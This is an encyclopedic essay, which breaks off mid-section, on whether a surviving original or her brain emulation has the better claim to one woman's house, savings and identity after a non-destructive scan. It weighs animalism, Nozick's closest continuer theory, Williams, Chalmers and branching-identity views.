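# Competing claims of a surviving original and its brain emulation

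## How a scan can leave two people with one past

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the usual version of the idea, which is to scan one brain in fine detail and build from the scan a software model faithful enough to act as that brain would. Most writers on the subject ask whether a person could survive this way. A separate problem arises if the scan does no harm. The scanned person goes home, the model starts running, and two beings now remember the same childhood, the same wedding and buying the same house, so each has some reason to claim the house as hers.

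In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg raises several legal questions but leaves them open. If someone copies one party to a contract, does the contract bind both copies? What happens to a marriage? How many votes do the copies get, and do they start out with equal shares of the property?

"The pre-scan person" means the one person who existed before the scan, "the original" means the biological person still alive after it, and "the emulation" means the running model.

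### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation by what happens inside the system, so a program can imitate a person without emulating anyone. In their definitions, a system's state x changes by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, give or take a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, no model could track one step for step, so they ask only that the emulation stay within the range of things the brain itself might have done under the same noise. Even a flawless emulation would therefore soon drift away from the original, whether or not the two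 had different experiences.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. In a dispute over a house, a program that only talks like the owner has no memory of buying it, so one can reject its claim without a theory of personal identity.

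The 2008 roadmap also ranks degrees of success. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom place three levels above it: filling a person's social role, having a mind, and preserving personal identity. They did not examine these levels, which they considered too poorly understood, but the dispute over entitlements starts with them.

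### Whether anyone can scan a living brain

Every existing method of mapping a brain down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, requires the brain to be dead. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which technicians fix the tissue chemically, take the brain out and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph the slices, software traces each neuron from one image to the next, and human reviewers correct the software's mistakes. If the laboratory runs a single emulation after a destructive scan like this, there is at most one claimant, and the argument is about whether the emulation is the person whose brain was scanned.

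A non-destructive scan would collect enough detail to build an emulation and leave the scanned person alive and unharmed. *Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), describes two ways it might work. One is brain imaging like that already used in hospitals, but sharp enough to record synapses in action, which Chalmers did not expect soon. The other is a swarm of tiny devices, each of which attaches to a neuron and learns to copy its behaviour without replacing it.

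As of 2026, harmless scanners still measure something much coarser than synapses. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 living people over five years and to train an AI model on the result. The volunteers will survive the scans, as the original does in this dispute. But the project's main instrument, functional MRI, tracks blood oxygenation and flow, and a single reading averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. A model trained on such data would be a simulation by the roadmap's definition, and it would represent the human brain in general rather than any one volunteer's.

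Zanichelli and colleagues go further and call the recording of every neuron in a living human brain "permanently out of reach", arguing that physics forces a trade-off between coverage and resolution. That is a strong forecast, given that they allow a speculative exception for the mouse, a technology called neural dust (tiny implanted sensors), and it is not obvious why physics would permanently rule it out in people. The forecast is also about recording activity. Scanning the brain's wiring harmlessly is a separate task, and nobody has a method for that either.

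Destructive methods have so far mapped whole brains no larger than an insect's. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, removed by surgeons during an epilepsy operation. That is 0.00007% of the whole brain, and only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells were fully checked in the original release.

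A map of a brain also falls short of an emulation. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for decades but still cannot emulate its brain activity, as the MIT doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Deng concludes that wiring alone carries too little information. Work on the fly has had more success. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steers a virtual body towards food, stops it to clean its antennae, and makes it eat. The company acknowledges that the neurons are heavily simplified, that separately trained controllers move the legs, and that learning is largely missing. Without learning, an emulated person could remember buying a house but not being told that she had lost it.

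Human-scale models also exist, in a sense. The Digital Twin Brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues review, simulates 86 billion simplified neurons and runs 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its builders estimated the wiring from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across, so it doesn't reproduce any person's actual synapses or, presumably, memories.

The case of two claimants is therefore hypothetical, and may stay so for a long time. It could arise even without a scan of a living brain. Chalmers imagines technicians preserving a brain at low temperature after death, copying it several times as scanners improve, and finally reviving it. The revived person would meet emulations who had been living her life for years.

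### What the dispute takes for granted

Anyone who argues over the emulation's rights to a house assumes that the emulation is conscious and faithful to the person scanned, but both assumptions are contested.

Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough in any material. Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that computing elements replace a person's neurons one at a time, each behaving exactly as the neuron it replaces. Her behaviour never changes, so she goes on saying that she is conscious. If her consciousness vanished at one particular replacement, a single neuron would have made all the difference, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, at some stage she would be seeing in shades of grey while sincerely reporting full colour. Chalmers finds that almost as hard to believe, and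 concludes that she most plausibly stays fully conscious throughout.

The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what each neuron does, which Chalmers grants for the sake of discussion. A biological theorist can also answer that a person's reports would stay the same even as experience faded, because reports are part of behaviour, which is stipulated to stay the same. No instrument could settle the question. The neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper tells the McGovern Institute that no existing theory of consciousness is good enough to make a measurement trustworthy, and that a theory that worked for human brains might not apply to machines.

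How detailed a scan must be to preserve personal identity is no more settled. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, records many disagreements about this. A scan of structure alone would lose whatever the brain held only as passing electrical activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to have no memory of the time just before the scan. They do not think this threatens identity, because people who wake from comas, or whose brain activity stops during a near-drowning in cold water, are still the same people afterward.

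If either assumption is false, the emulation has a weak claim or none, and the original keeps her things without dispute. The case is hard only if both are true, so the rest of this report assumes they are.

### Ana's case

Ana owns a house worth 300,000, has savings of 100,000 and owes 80,000 on a loan, so her net worth is 320,000. She has a spouse, a child, a job, a passport, a vote and online accounts. One morning she has a non-destructive scan and goes home. That afternoon the laboratory starts the emulation, who also expects to go home.

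Both Anas remember buying the house, earning the savings, taking out the loan, marrying and bringing up the child, and both know the passwords. In the basic version of the case, pre-scan Ana left no instructions about who should have what. Nobody has lied, and the two agree about every event up to the scan.

Whether the original and the emulation can both be Ana depends on which kind of identity is meant. Two new billiard balls that match in every respect are qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. Numerical identity is the relation of being one and the same thing, so a white ball that is painted red remains numerically the same ball. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, use this example to explain that questions of personal identity are usually questions about numerical identity. Asking whether the woman in the house is Ana means asking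 whether she is the very person who bought it, however much she may have changed.

Applied to the two Anas, numerical identity gives trouble within a few steps:

1. Suppose the original is the same person as pre-scan Ana.
2. Suppose the emulation is also the same person as pre-scan Ana.
3. Numerical identity is symmetric (if A is B, then B is A) and transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C). So the original is the same person as the emulation.
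4. But she is not. The original can be asleep in the house while the emulation is awake in the laboratory. An injury to one does not hurt the other, and either could die while the other lived on.
5. So at least one of the two suppositions is false.

Thomas Hobbes described the same difficulty using a ship. Sailors replace its planks one at a time until none of the old wood is left, and somebody collects the discarded planks and builds a second ship from them. Each ship continues the old one in some way, but Hobbes thought it absurd to call both of them numerically the same ship.

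The argument leaves open which supposition to give up. Perhaps the original is Ana and the emulation is someone new. Logic also allows the reverse, or that neither is Ana. Woike and colleagues note that some philosophers prefer to revise the concept of a person so that transitivity still holds after the split.

The argument also does not dispute psychological continuity, the relation that makes the emulation's claim attractive. This relation consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at different times. One person can be psychologically continuous with two distinct people, much as one mother can have two daughters. Pre-scan Ana is continuous in this way with the original and, given a faithful scan, with the emulation as well. Psychological continuity therefore cannot be enough for numerical identity by itself, or step 3 would make the original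 and the emulation the same person. Anyone who thinks that personal identity is a matter of psychology has to add a condition, such as the absence of a rival, or accept that identity is less important than it seemed.

In fission, one person is followed by two who each have a claim to be that person. In the standard example, which is older than the debate about uploading, a brain is divided and each half is put into a new body, where it works well on its own. Ana's case is less even because the original has the old body and brain, and the emulation has neither. Proponents of the competing views disagree mainly about how much that difference should count.

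### One Martin Guerre

Courts have dealt with two people claiming the same life, but never with two who were both honest. In the sixteenth century, Arnaud du Tilh impersonated Martin Guerre, a Frenchman who had gone to war. For three years du Tilh lived with Guerre's wife and children and held his property, until the real Guerre returned and faced him at the trial. As Woike and colleagues tell it, Guerre's presence was enough evidence, and in September 1560 the hangman executed du Tilh in front of Guerre's house.

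The trial could end that way because everyone involved assumed that at most one of the two men was Martin Guerre. Once the court knew which one, the name, the marriage and the property all went to him. The law could let the two Anas own a house jointly, as it does for other pairs of people, but it has no way to treat both of them as the one person who bought it.

The procedure does not work in Ana's case. Du Tilh did not get his memories of Guerre's life by living it, but the emulation's memories come from Ana's own brain through the scan, and she is not pretending. No witness could settle the matter, because there is no hidden fact about who did what. A judge could know everything that happened and still have to decide what Ana's house, debts and family have to do with numerical identity. Chalmers notes that if the pre-scan person survives as both the original and the emulation, it is unclear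 why the emulation should have fewer rights.

The answers on offer are these:

- The original keeps everything, because she alone is Ana, whether as the same living organism or, on Robert Nozick's theory, as the later being that continues Ana most closely.
- Both have an equal claim, because Ana has branched and neither descendant is a better continuation of her than the other.
- Neither is Ana, who ceased to exist when she split, so the law has to distribute what she had much as it distributes a dead person's estate.
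- Shares should not depend on who is identical to whom, and should rest instead on things such as need, prior agreement or what Derek Parfit called Relation R, the psychological link that Ana has to both of them.

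## The case for the original keeping everything

The original's case begins with the fact that she spent a morning in a scanner and went home, which would not normally raise any question about whether she still owned her house. Anyone who thinks she no longer owns all of it has to explain how starting the emulation changed that.

### The organism that went home

Animalism is the view that each of us is a living organism. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson applies this view to uploading. A material thing can exchange all its parts over the years, as an organism does by eating and breathing, but Olson holds that it cannot exchange them all at once. So nobody can move a material thing by sending information about it. A scan may destroy the organism or leave it unharmed, but either way the organism that was once an embryo stays behind and does not become the computer.

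For an animalist, who holds that a person is a human organism, Ana's case is easy. The original is the same organism that signed for the house. The emulation did not exist then, so she could not have signed for it, however vividly she remembers doing so. The quality of the scan makes no difference, and nobody has to weigh the two claims against each other.

The best-known objection to animalism is based on brain transplants. Harold Noonan's *Personal Identity* (2003) retells the standard case, in which surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's skull and the man who wakes up has Robinson's body with Brown's memories and character. Noonan writes that most modern philosophers who have thought about it cannot honestly deny that this man is Brown. If they are right, a person can leave nearly all of the organism behind, and animalism is false. But this gives the emulation's claim very little support,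 because the original has Ana's brain as well as the rest of her. Olson points out that a scan leaves the brain behind too. For the emulation to be Ana, it must also be true that a person can leave her entire brain behind.

Many philosophers are open to that claim. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, compared with 17% for a biological one. The original's advocates therefore also need an argument for people who think that memory and character are what count.

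### Charles, Robert and Guy Fawkes

Bernard Williams's *Problems of the Self* (1973) reprints an argument from the 1950s aimed at those people. In his example, a man called Charles wakes up one morning with a new character and new apparent memories. All the memories that historians can check fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, and the rest are plausible. It can seem that Fawkes has come back in Charles's body.

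But if this could happen to Charles, it could happen at the same moment to his brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, for the same reason that the original and the emulation can't both be numerically the same person as pre-scan Ana, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. The sensible description is that each has mysteriously become like Fawkes. Williams then removes Robert from the case. Charles's relation to Fawkes is exactly the same as before, so we should still say that he has become like Fawkes, not that he is Fawkes.

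Memories that fit Ana's life fail as a test of identity in the same way, because any number of people could have them at once. The laboratory could run ten more emulations from the same file, and each would remember buying the house for the same reason the first does.

Critics replied that bodily continuity faces the same problem, because a man might split down the middle like an amoeba. Williams answers that anyone who properly traced such a man's body through time would find the split and know not to identify either half with him. Checking memories, however thoroughly, would never reveal the rival. Ana's body can be traced from the woman who signed the deed, through the scanner, to the woman in the house without a split, because the scanner read her brain without dividing it.

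The comparison with Charles may seem unfair to the emulation, because her memories have a known cause and his do not. Williams also considers a case much closer to hers, in which a device stores all the information in a brain and prints it into new brains in new bodies. He thinks the resulting people would all be the same person in one sense, as two performances of *Figaro* are the same opera, but would be several people in the sense we use when we count the people in a room. The emulation may well be an Ana in the first sense, but the buyer in a deed of sale is a particular person in the second sense.

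Williams concedes that the step from the case with two brothers to the case with one is not a proof. Someone could insist that the number of candidates matters, so that Charles is Fawkes if he is the only candidate but not if Robert is one too. Robert Nozick built a theory of identity on that idea.

### Nozick's procedure

Nozick set out the closest continuer theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), and the blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) reproduces long extracts. A continuer of Ana is a later being whose properties grow out of hers. Resemblance is not enough, so a chance assembly of molecules with all her memories would not be one. Woike and colleagues turn the theory into a decision tree, which for Ana runs as follows:

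1. Does anything after the scan continue Ana at all? If not, she no longer exists.
2. Is any continuer close enough to be her? If not, she no longer exists.
3. Is one of them closer than all the others? If so, that one is Ana. If two tie for first place, neither is Ana.

Both claimants pass the first question, and on a psychological view both pass the second. The answer then depends on how we measure closeness. Nozick treats it as a weighted sum of several kinds of continuity and deliberately leaves the weights open. Suppose only two kinds count, with weight b on the body and 1 − b on psychology, and each claimant scores 1 or 0 on each. The original has both continuities and scores (1 − b) + b = 1. The emulation has Ana's psychology but none of her body, so she scores 1 − b, which is b less than the original. If the body counts for a fifth, the scores are 1 and 0.8, and the original is Ana.

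So bodily continuity only has to matter a little for the original to win, because the claimants are equal in every other respect. Nozick reaches the same verdict in a harder case, where somebody measures your body and builds a perfect physical duplicate of it, including the brain. He says that you continue and the duplicate is somebody else. His case is harder because the duplicate would be closer to you than the emulation is to Ana. Nathaniel Brown, who defends Nozick's theory in the master's thesis *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (2024), suggests that "duplication" may be a better word than "uploading" for what a non-destructive scan does.

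If the body counts for nothing, b is zero and the claimants tie. On Nozick's rule neither of them is then Ana, who stopped existing when the emulation started, even though the woman in the house noticed nothing. A very small b may not help the original either. Nozick wonders whether a continuer must "decisively beat out the competition", in which case a lead of 0.05 might still count as a tie. Woike and colleagues note that a small difference might be enough, such as one continuer having served as the model for the other. That would favour the original, but somebody has to decide that the difference matters.

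Nozick's answer to who decides is awkward for a court. He thinks no single set of weights is correct, and that each person's own weighting helps determine who she will be. (Woike and colleagues have since measured how members of the public weigh these factors.) If Ana prized her body before the scan, the original is Ana. If she thought of it as a vehicle for her mind, perhaps nobody is. Both claimants woke up with her opinion on the matter, but with 320,000 at stake, each now has a motive to remember it differently.

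### When identity depends on a rival

Many philosophers reject any theory of this kind because it makes identity depend on a third party. Noonan calls the rule it breaks the "only x and y principle": whether an earlier x and a later y are the same thing should depend on facts about x and y, not on whether some z exists. Olson argues that if psychological continuity were enough for survival as long as there was no rival, Martians could end his existence in mid-sentence by secretly scanning his brain and running the result, and nobody would know, including the man who finished the sentence.

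The natural repair is to let the body break the tie, so the man at the desk is still Olson. Olson finds this arbitrary. If people can survive destructive uploading, they can survive without their bodies, so he sees no reason why the body should matter when there are two candidates. I think this objection is only half right against Nozick in particular.

His weighted sum counts the body in every case. An emulation who scores 0.8 may be close enough to be Ana if the original is dead, but if the original is alive and scores 1, the original is Ana. This answers the objection that the body suddenly starts to matter when the original survives, but the emulation's identity still depends on whether somebody else is alive.

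Nozick defends that dependence with a story about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. As Noonan retells it, three of the twenty members reach Istanbul, keep meeting, and hear in 1943 that all the others are dead. They announce that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine members have been meeting in America all along, and they readily admit that the American group is the Circle and theirs is an offshoot, although nothing about their own group has changed except what its members know about a rival.

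Noonan replies that the story is about who deserves a title. The Istanbul philosophers claimed the name "the Vienna Circle" and turned out not to have the best claim to it, which doesn't show whether one thing's identity can depend on another's existence. This seems right, but Noonan does not discuss how it bears on Ana's property. Legal claims often depend on whether there are rival claimants. A nephew may inherit a house if his aunt left no children, and get nothing if she left a child. So a rule that gives the house to the closest continuer could be sensible, even if it is hopeless as a theory of identity. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Marc Slors (2004) argues instead that Nozick's theory is real metaphysics, and that philosophers cannot solve the problem of fission by looking only at facts internal to the person.

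### If the original dies a minute later

Suppose the laboratory starts the emulation at once, and a minute later the original dies of an unrelated stroke. Does the emulation become Ana?

Nozick discusses a similar case, in which surgeons transplant half of a sick man's brain into a new body while the old body stays alive for a while. He sees two simple answers and dislikes both. One is that the man dies with his old body. But if the old body had died immediately, he would have survived in the new one, and it seems unfair for him to be "doomed by an echo of his former self". The other is that the man moves into the new body when the old one dies, but this leaves unexplained who was in the new body before then and what became of that person.

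Nozick's reply depends on how long the overlap lasts. The person in the new body can be the original man if the old body lingers for a minute, but if it lingers for three years, the original man dies with it and the duplicate does not become him. Nozick reaches this result by judging continuity over a whole life rather than moment by moment. In the one-minute case, the long stretches before and after the operation continue each other more closely than either continues the brief stretch in the dying body. The man would have a short gap in his existence, like a watch taken apart for repair and put back together.

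Under this reply, the emulation is Ana if the overlap lasts one minute but somebody else if it lasts three years. The answer is humane but has several problems. Nozick himself points out that if the person in the new body commits a crime during the overlap, when the man supposedly does not exist, surely we may still punish him for it later. He admits to "a morass of difficulties" here. His patient also kept half a brain, and the emulation keeps none. Nozick does think that a dying person could survive the transfer of her brain patterns into a blank brain, but he leaves unresolved a case much more like Ana's, whose emulation was not meant to replace her. In that case, somebody shoots the original while a machine is sending out the information for what was meant to be only a duplicate.

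The lack of a cut-off is a bigger problem when property is at stake. Somewhere between a minute and three years, there would have to be a point before which the original's death leaves the emulation owning a house worth 300,000, and after which it leaves the house to Ana's spouse and child. A legislature could pick thirty days, but Nozick himself says that we are unwilling to treat our own identity as something for others to stipulate. It is also strange that the original's health this month should determine whether the emulation was Ana last Tuesday.

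Uniqueness rules also give the emulation a motive to murder the original. Williams objected that such rules would let someone make B identical with A "just by suppressing the rival candidate". On Nozick's reply, an emulation who arranged the original's death in the first minute would become Ana. Inheritance law disqualifies heirs who murder, but nobody could disqualify the emulation from being Ana.

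An animalist needs no cut-off for how long the overlap lasted. On this view, Ana died of a stroke, the emulation is a different person whether the overlap lasted a minute or three years, and the house goes to Ana's heirs. David Lewis's *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) avoids the cut-off differently, by holding that his fission case involved two people all along, who shared their early lives. One dies soon after the split and the other lives for many years, and neither turns into the other. The original's advocates therefore do better to rely on her body or brain alone than on a comparison with the emulation. But they must then also say that destructive uploading kills, since on their view nobody survives leaving her whole body and brain behind.

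### From Dave's possessions to Dave

Chalmers argues in the other direction, from the harmless scan to the deadly one. Technicians upload a man called Dave and leave him unhurt, so that there is now a BioDave with the old body and a DigiDave in the computer. Chalmers finds it natural to hold that BioDave has rights to Dave's possessions and friends which DigiDave lacks, and that he has them because he is Dave. This supports the first premise of a short argument:

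1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave there, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

If the argument works, destructive uploading would kill Dave, so he should avoid it. Chalmers presents the argument as the case for pessimism but does not accept it himself. A follower of Nozick can reject the second premise, though Chalmers notes that some will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts in this way. He prefers to reply that the harmless scan is a case of fission, which puts BioDave and DigiDave on a par. He says he has no settled view of personal identity. He leans towards thinking people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

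So Chalmers offers the original partial support at most. He reports the intuition that the possessions belong to the original, but then recommends a reply that undercuts it. The intuition is also weak evidence about identity, because other facts could explain it. BioDave has the keys and lives in the house, and Dave's friends recognise his face. Someone who had never thought about personal identity might let him keep the possessions for those reasons alone.

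### Title, possession and records

A lawyer for the original could therefore try to argue without metaphysics. The original lives in the house. Her face matches the passport, and the bank and the lender have dealt with her for years. Property normally changes hands through a recognised event such as a sale, a gift, a death or a court order, and a brain scan isn't one. Knowing the passwords to her accounts doesn't make the emulation their owner. The original also still owes the 80,000, and the lender knows to collect it from her.

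This rule also protects people from theft. Suppose every running copy of Ana had a right to an equal share of her net worth of 320,000. Someone who stole her scan could cut her share to 160,000 by running it once, and to 32,000 by running it nine times. If copying transfers nothing, the thief can still do a great deal of harm but can't reduce her share by running copies.

The emulation has a good answer, however, which is that she is Ana and needs no transfer to own her own house. The land register lists one name, and both women go by that name. Common-law courts generally leave a possessor undisturbed until somebody proves a better title, and the emulation would struggle to prove that hers is better. But a co-owner does not lose her share because the other owner lives in the house. Possession beats only a weaker claim, so the lawyer must still explain why the emulation's claim is weaker.

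A legislature could settle the matter by giving the original a higher legal status. In *Copy Rights*, written for the shared science-fiction setting Orion's Arm, Sandberg (2001) imagines some jurisdictions that give the original, or "prime individual", more rights than the copies. Copies might have a right to life, so that nobody may delete them against their wishes, but no right to property. Sandberg also describes more equal arrangements and does not argue for any of them. A rule favouring the original would be easy to apply, since a court would only need to know which claimant was the biological one, and it would work as well for thirty emulations as for one. But the original would have this status only because the law conferred it, so the emulation could fairly ask why the original should get it instead of her.

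### Owning the emulation herself

If the original owns everything that came from Ana, perhaps she owns the emulation too. In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) argue that people are the moral and legal owners of their AI twins. They use "AI twin" to mean a program, built from a person's data, that simulates that person's knowledge and behaviour. One of their examples is DigiDan, a language model that researchers trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They start from the common intuition that personal data belongs to the person it is about. Developers build the twin from that data, so the twin should belong to the same person. They argue mainly against the companies that hold people's data and against current law, which they think favours whoever owns the infrastructure.

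That is a reasonable position against a company. But Jurcys and colleagues are writing about simulations, and Ana's emulation is, by assumption, a conscious person. Applying their position to the emulation requires the further premise that one person can own another who was made from the first person's data. Parents do not own their child, even though they supply all the genetic information from which the child grows.

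It is also unclear whose data the scan contains, since it records a childhood that both women remember. Calling it the original's data and not the emulation's assumes that only the original is Ana, which is the point in dispute. The argument is stronger for the scan file before anyone runs it, because a file is a thing. Ana has a strong claim to stop the laboratory from selling it or starting a second emulation.

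### Being Ana and keeping what Ana had

It could be true that the original is Ana but false that she should keep everything Ana had, or the reverse.

People lose property through divorce, tax, bankruptcy and their own promises without becoming anyone else. If Ana had promised half of her savings to the emulation before the scan, the original could not escape the promise by proving that she was Ana, because that is why it would bind her. Even without a promise, she might owe something to a new person whom she chose to bring into existence. Conversely, if Nozick's tie is real and neither woman is Ana, a legislature could still give the house to the original as the prime individual, because she needs somewhere to sleep and the neighbours know her.

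To get from the first claim to the second, the original's advocates need two more premises. One is that what a person owns stays hers until something takes it away, which is ordinary property law and hard to fault. The other is that the scan gave nobody else a claim on it. Animalism cannot supply that second premise, because it is an account of what we are. Olson (2022) asks in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* whether uploading might be just as good for us, as far as our interests go, even if it could not move us into a computer. If it might, then Ana had reason before the scan to care how both the emulation and the original would live, and the savings were there to provide for her future.

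## The case that both are continuations with equal standing

The emulation's advocates can accept that the original is Ana and argue that the emulation continues Ana just as well. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, recommend this model for cases like hers. They propose that a mind can split into several descendants, each with equal standing in relation to the mind they came from, which philosophers call branching identity. If this is correct, the original does not strengthen her claim by pointing out that she went home from the scanner, because the emulation can also trace her life back to the woman who was scanned.

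### Surviving with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and Wiley and Koene note that doctors and relatives still say the patient survived. One argument for branching starts there:

1. A person can survive with only the left half of her brain, or with only the right half.
2. Whether one half continues her cannot depend on what happens to the other half.
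3. So if both halves went on living separately, both would continue her.
4. Each half was enough because of the psychology it carried, whatever it was made of.
5. So a faithful emulation and the living brain it came from would both continue her.

Nozick's followers deny premise 2 because they think the existence of a rival can determine whether a person survives. Animalists deny premise 4. Nobody knows the minimum amount of psychology required. A cautious version of the view requires at least half, because the surgical patients keep roughly that much, and Ana's emulation has nearly all of hers.

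Some defenders of branching think it has already happened. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, and in laboratory tests the halves can then respond independently. If such a patient has two streams of consciousness, one person's stream has become two. But researchers disagree about whether there are two, and the patient still lives as one person, socially and legally.

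A second argument supports premise 4. Suppose tiny devices have learned to do the work of every neuron in Ana's head, and a switch passes control between neurons and devices every 30 milliseconds, too fast for her to notice. If only the biological brain could continue Ana, someone new would replace her many times during a single sentence, yet the sentence would continue without a pause, which is hard to believe. An animalist can deny that anyone is replaced, because the same organism is present throughout, whichever parts are doing the work. There are also never two Anas at once in this case, because the devices and the neurons take turns.

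### Slowly or all at once

Wiley and Koene argue mainly by comparing two procedures that destroy the brain. In gradual replacement, devices replace the neurons a few at a time. In scan-and-copy, technicians preserve, slice and scan the brain, then build an artificial one from the data. Wiley and Koene think it is inconsistent to expect to survive the first but not the second, as many people do. They link the two with an imaginary third procedure, instant replacement, in which a master switch replaces every neuron at once. They stipulate that all three produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom.

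1. Scan-and-copy differs from instant replacement only in how far the new brain is from the old one.
2. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. (This is the premise to deny.)
3. Neither distance nor speed can make the difference between surviving and dying.
4. So a person survives both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or neither.

Even gradual replacement moves a brain's functions some distance, because a device cannot occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces. Each neuron's function moves by 10 to 100 microns, which adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres over 86 billion neurons. Anyone who thinks a move of a few metres across an operating room would be fatal has to say at what distance it becomes fatal. Otherwise they must hold that two brains, identical atom for atom, contain different proportions of the old person and a new one.

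Speed raises the same difficulty. Replacing a brain in 100 days would mean swapping 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day would mean swapping a million. If the patient survives slow replacement but not instant replacement, then at some speed in between, replacing the neurons slightly faster kills her, even though it produces exactly the same brain.

Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015) replies that this does not do justice to the objection, which never really rested on physical separation. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, suggests a better basis for it. An ordinary object persists because its state at one moment causes its state at the next, through a process inside the object. Philosophers call this immanent causation. A car that gets new parts one at a time remains the same car, but if mechanics discard every part in a day and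 assemble the same model from new ones, the result is a different car. For Weber, speed matters only as a sign of how much the old brain contributes to producing each new state. It contributes much in gradual replacement and little or nothing in the other two procedures.

Weber's point supports the original, whose brain today comes from her brain yesterday in the ordinary way, whereas a laboratory built the emulation from a file. The emulation can answer that people may not persist in the way cars do. Weber thinks it plausible that they do, but someone who already believes that memory and character are what count has little reason to accept the comparison.

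Even if the argument works, it does not cover Ana's case, because her brain was not destroyed. Nozick's followers can accept its conclusion and still favour a surviving original. Wiley and Koene set that case aside until their conclusion, but they point out that gradual replacement could also leave the original intact, if the devices copied the neurons without removing them. So the possibility of a surviving original cannot show that scan-and-copy fails where gradual replacement succeeds.

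### Looking out of the same eyes

Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, takes up Ana's kind of case directly. People often imagine that if they were awake during a harmless scan, they would simply go on looking out of the same eyes, so the emulation would have to be someone else. Wiley calls this circular, because "they" already means the people with the original bodies. The emulation will remember lying in the scanner and then finding herself somewhere new. The argument can run like this:

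1. If Ana's stream of consciousness continued only in the original, something about the stream would tie it to the original and not to the emulation. (An opponent should deny this.)
2. Her sense of where she is cannot be the tie. People wake up in a different place from where they fell asleep, or put on a virtual reality headset, and remain themselves.
3. Her train of thought cannot be the tie. By assumption, her last thought before the split leads as smoothly to the emulation's next thought as to the original's.
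4. Unbroken brain activity cannot be the tie. Neurons stop working below about 21°C, yet doctors have revived patients who had cooled to below 14°C. One of them had gone an hour without a single neuron firing, and nobody thinks that a new person woke up.
5. So the stream continues equally in both.

Wiley supports premise 2 with a thought experiment in which the emulation is in a room that looks exactly like the scanning room, while a headset shows the original a different room. Anyone who judges by felt continuity must then say that the emulation is Ana and the original is the copy. Wiley concludes that neither woman could know from her own experience which one she was. The laboratory staff would know, however, so a court could still find out.

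This is a good answer to people who say they can tell where their stream would go by imagining it. An animalist doesn't rely on that claim, because she thinks a person continues as the same living organism, whether or not anyone can feel it. Wiley regards a retreat to the body as changing the criterion mid-argument, but the animalist has held that criterion from the start. The cold patients also support her view, since the patient's own brain lasted through that hour. Wiley would say that what mattered was the information in the brain, which a scan can copy, and the medical cases are consistent with both views.

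Wiley also thinks that we ask about identity in the wrong direction. Memories are only of the past, so Wiley treats personal identity as a one-way relation, from a later person back to an earlier one. The original and the emulation can each say that she used to be pre-scan Ana, and there is no proper question about which of them pre-scan Ana became. This blocks the proof that the original and the emulation must be the same person, because that proof depends on identity holding in both directions. The view is not much use to pre-scan Ana, however, because she has to decide beforehand whether to have the scan and what to sign, and her questions are about the future. Wiley advises her to ask how the people who come later will feel about her.

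### Two people with one signature

Three other accounts let both women trace themselves back to pre-scan Ana without contradiction, and they differ about who bought her house.

David Lewis took a person to be a series of momentary stages, linked by psychological continuity and connectedness. On this view, one person consists of the stages before the scan and the original's later stages, and another consists of the same early stages and the emulation's later ones. They were always two people, even though they shared stages before the scan, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The transitivity argument depends on "pre-scan Ana" naming one person, but on Lewis's account it names two.

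Two people therefore bought the house, although they shared one body at the time and there was only one signature. Both had owned it since then, so neither took anything from the other on the day of the scan. The name in the land register was correct, but it misleadingly suggested that there was only one owner.

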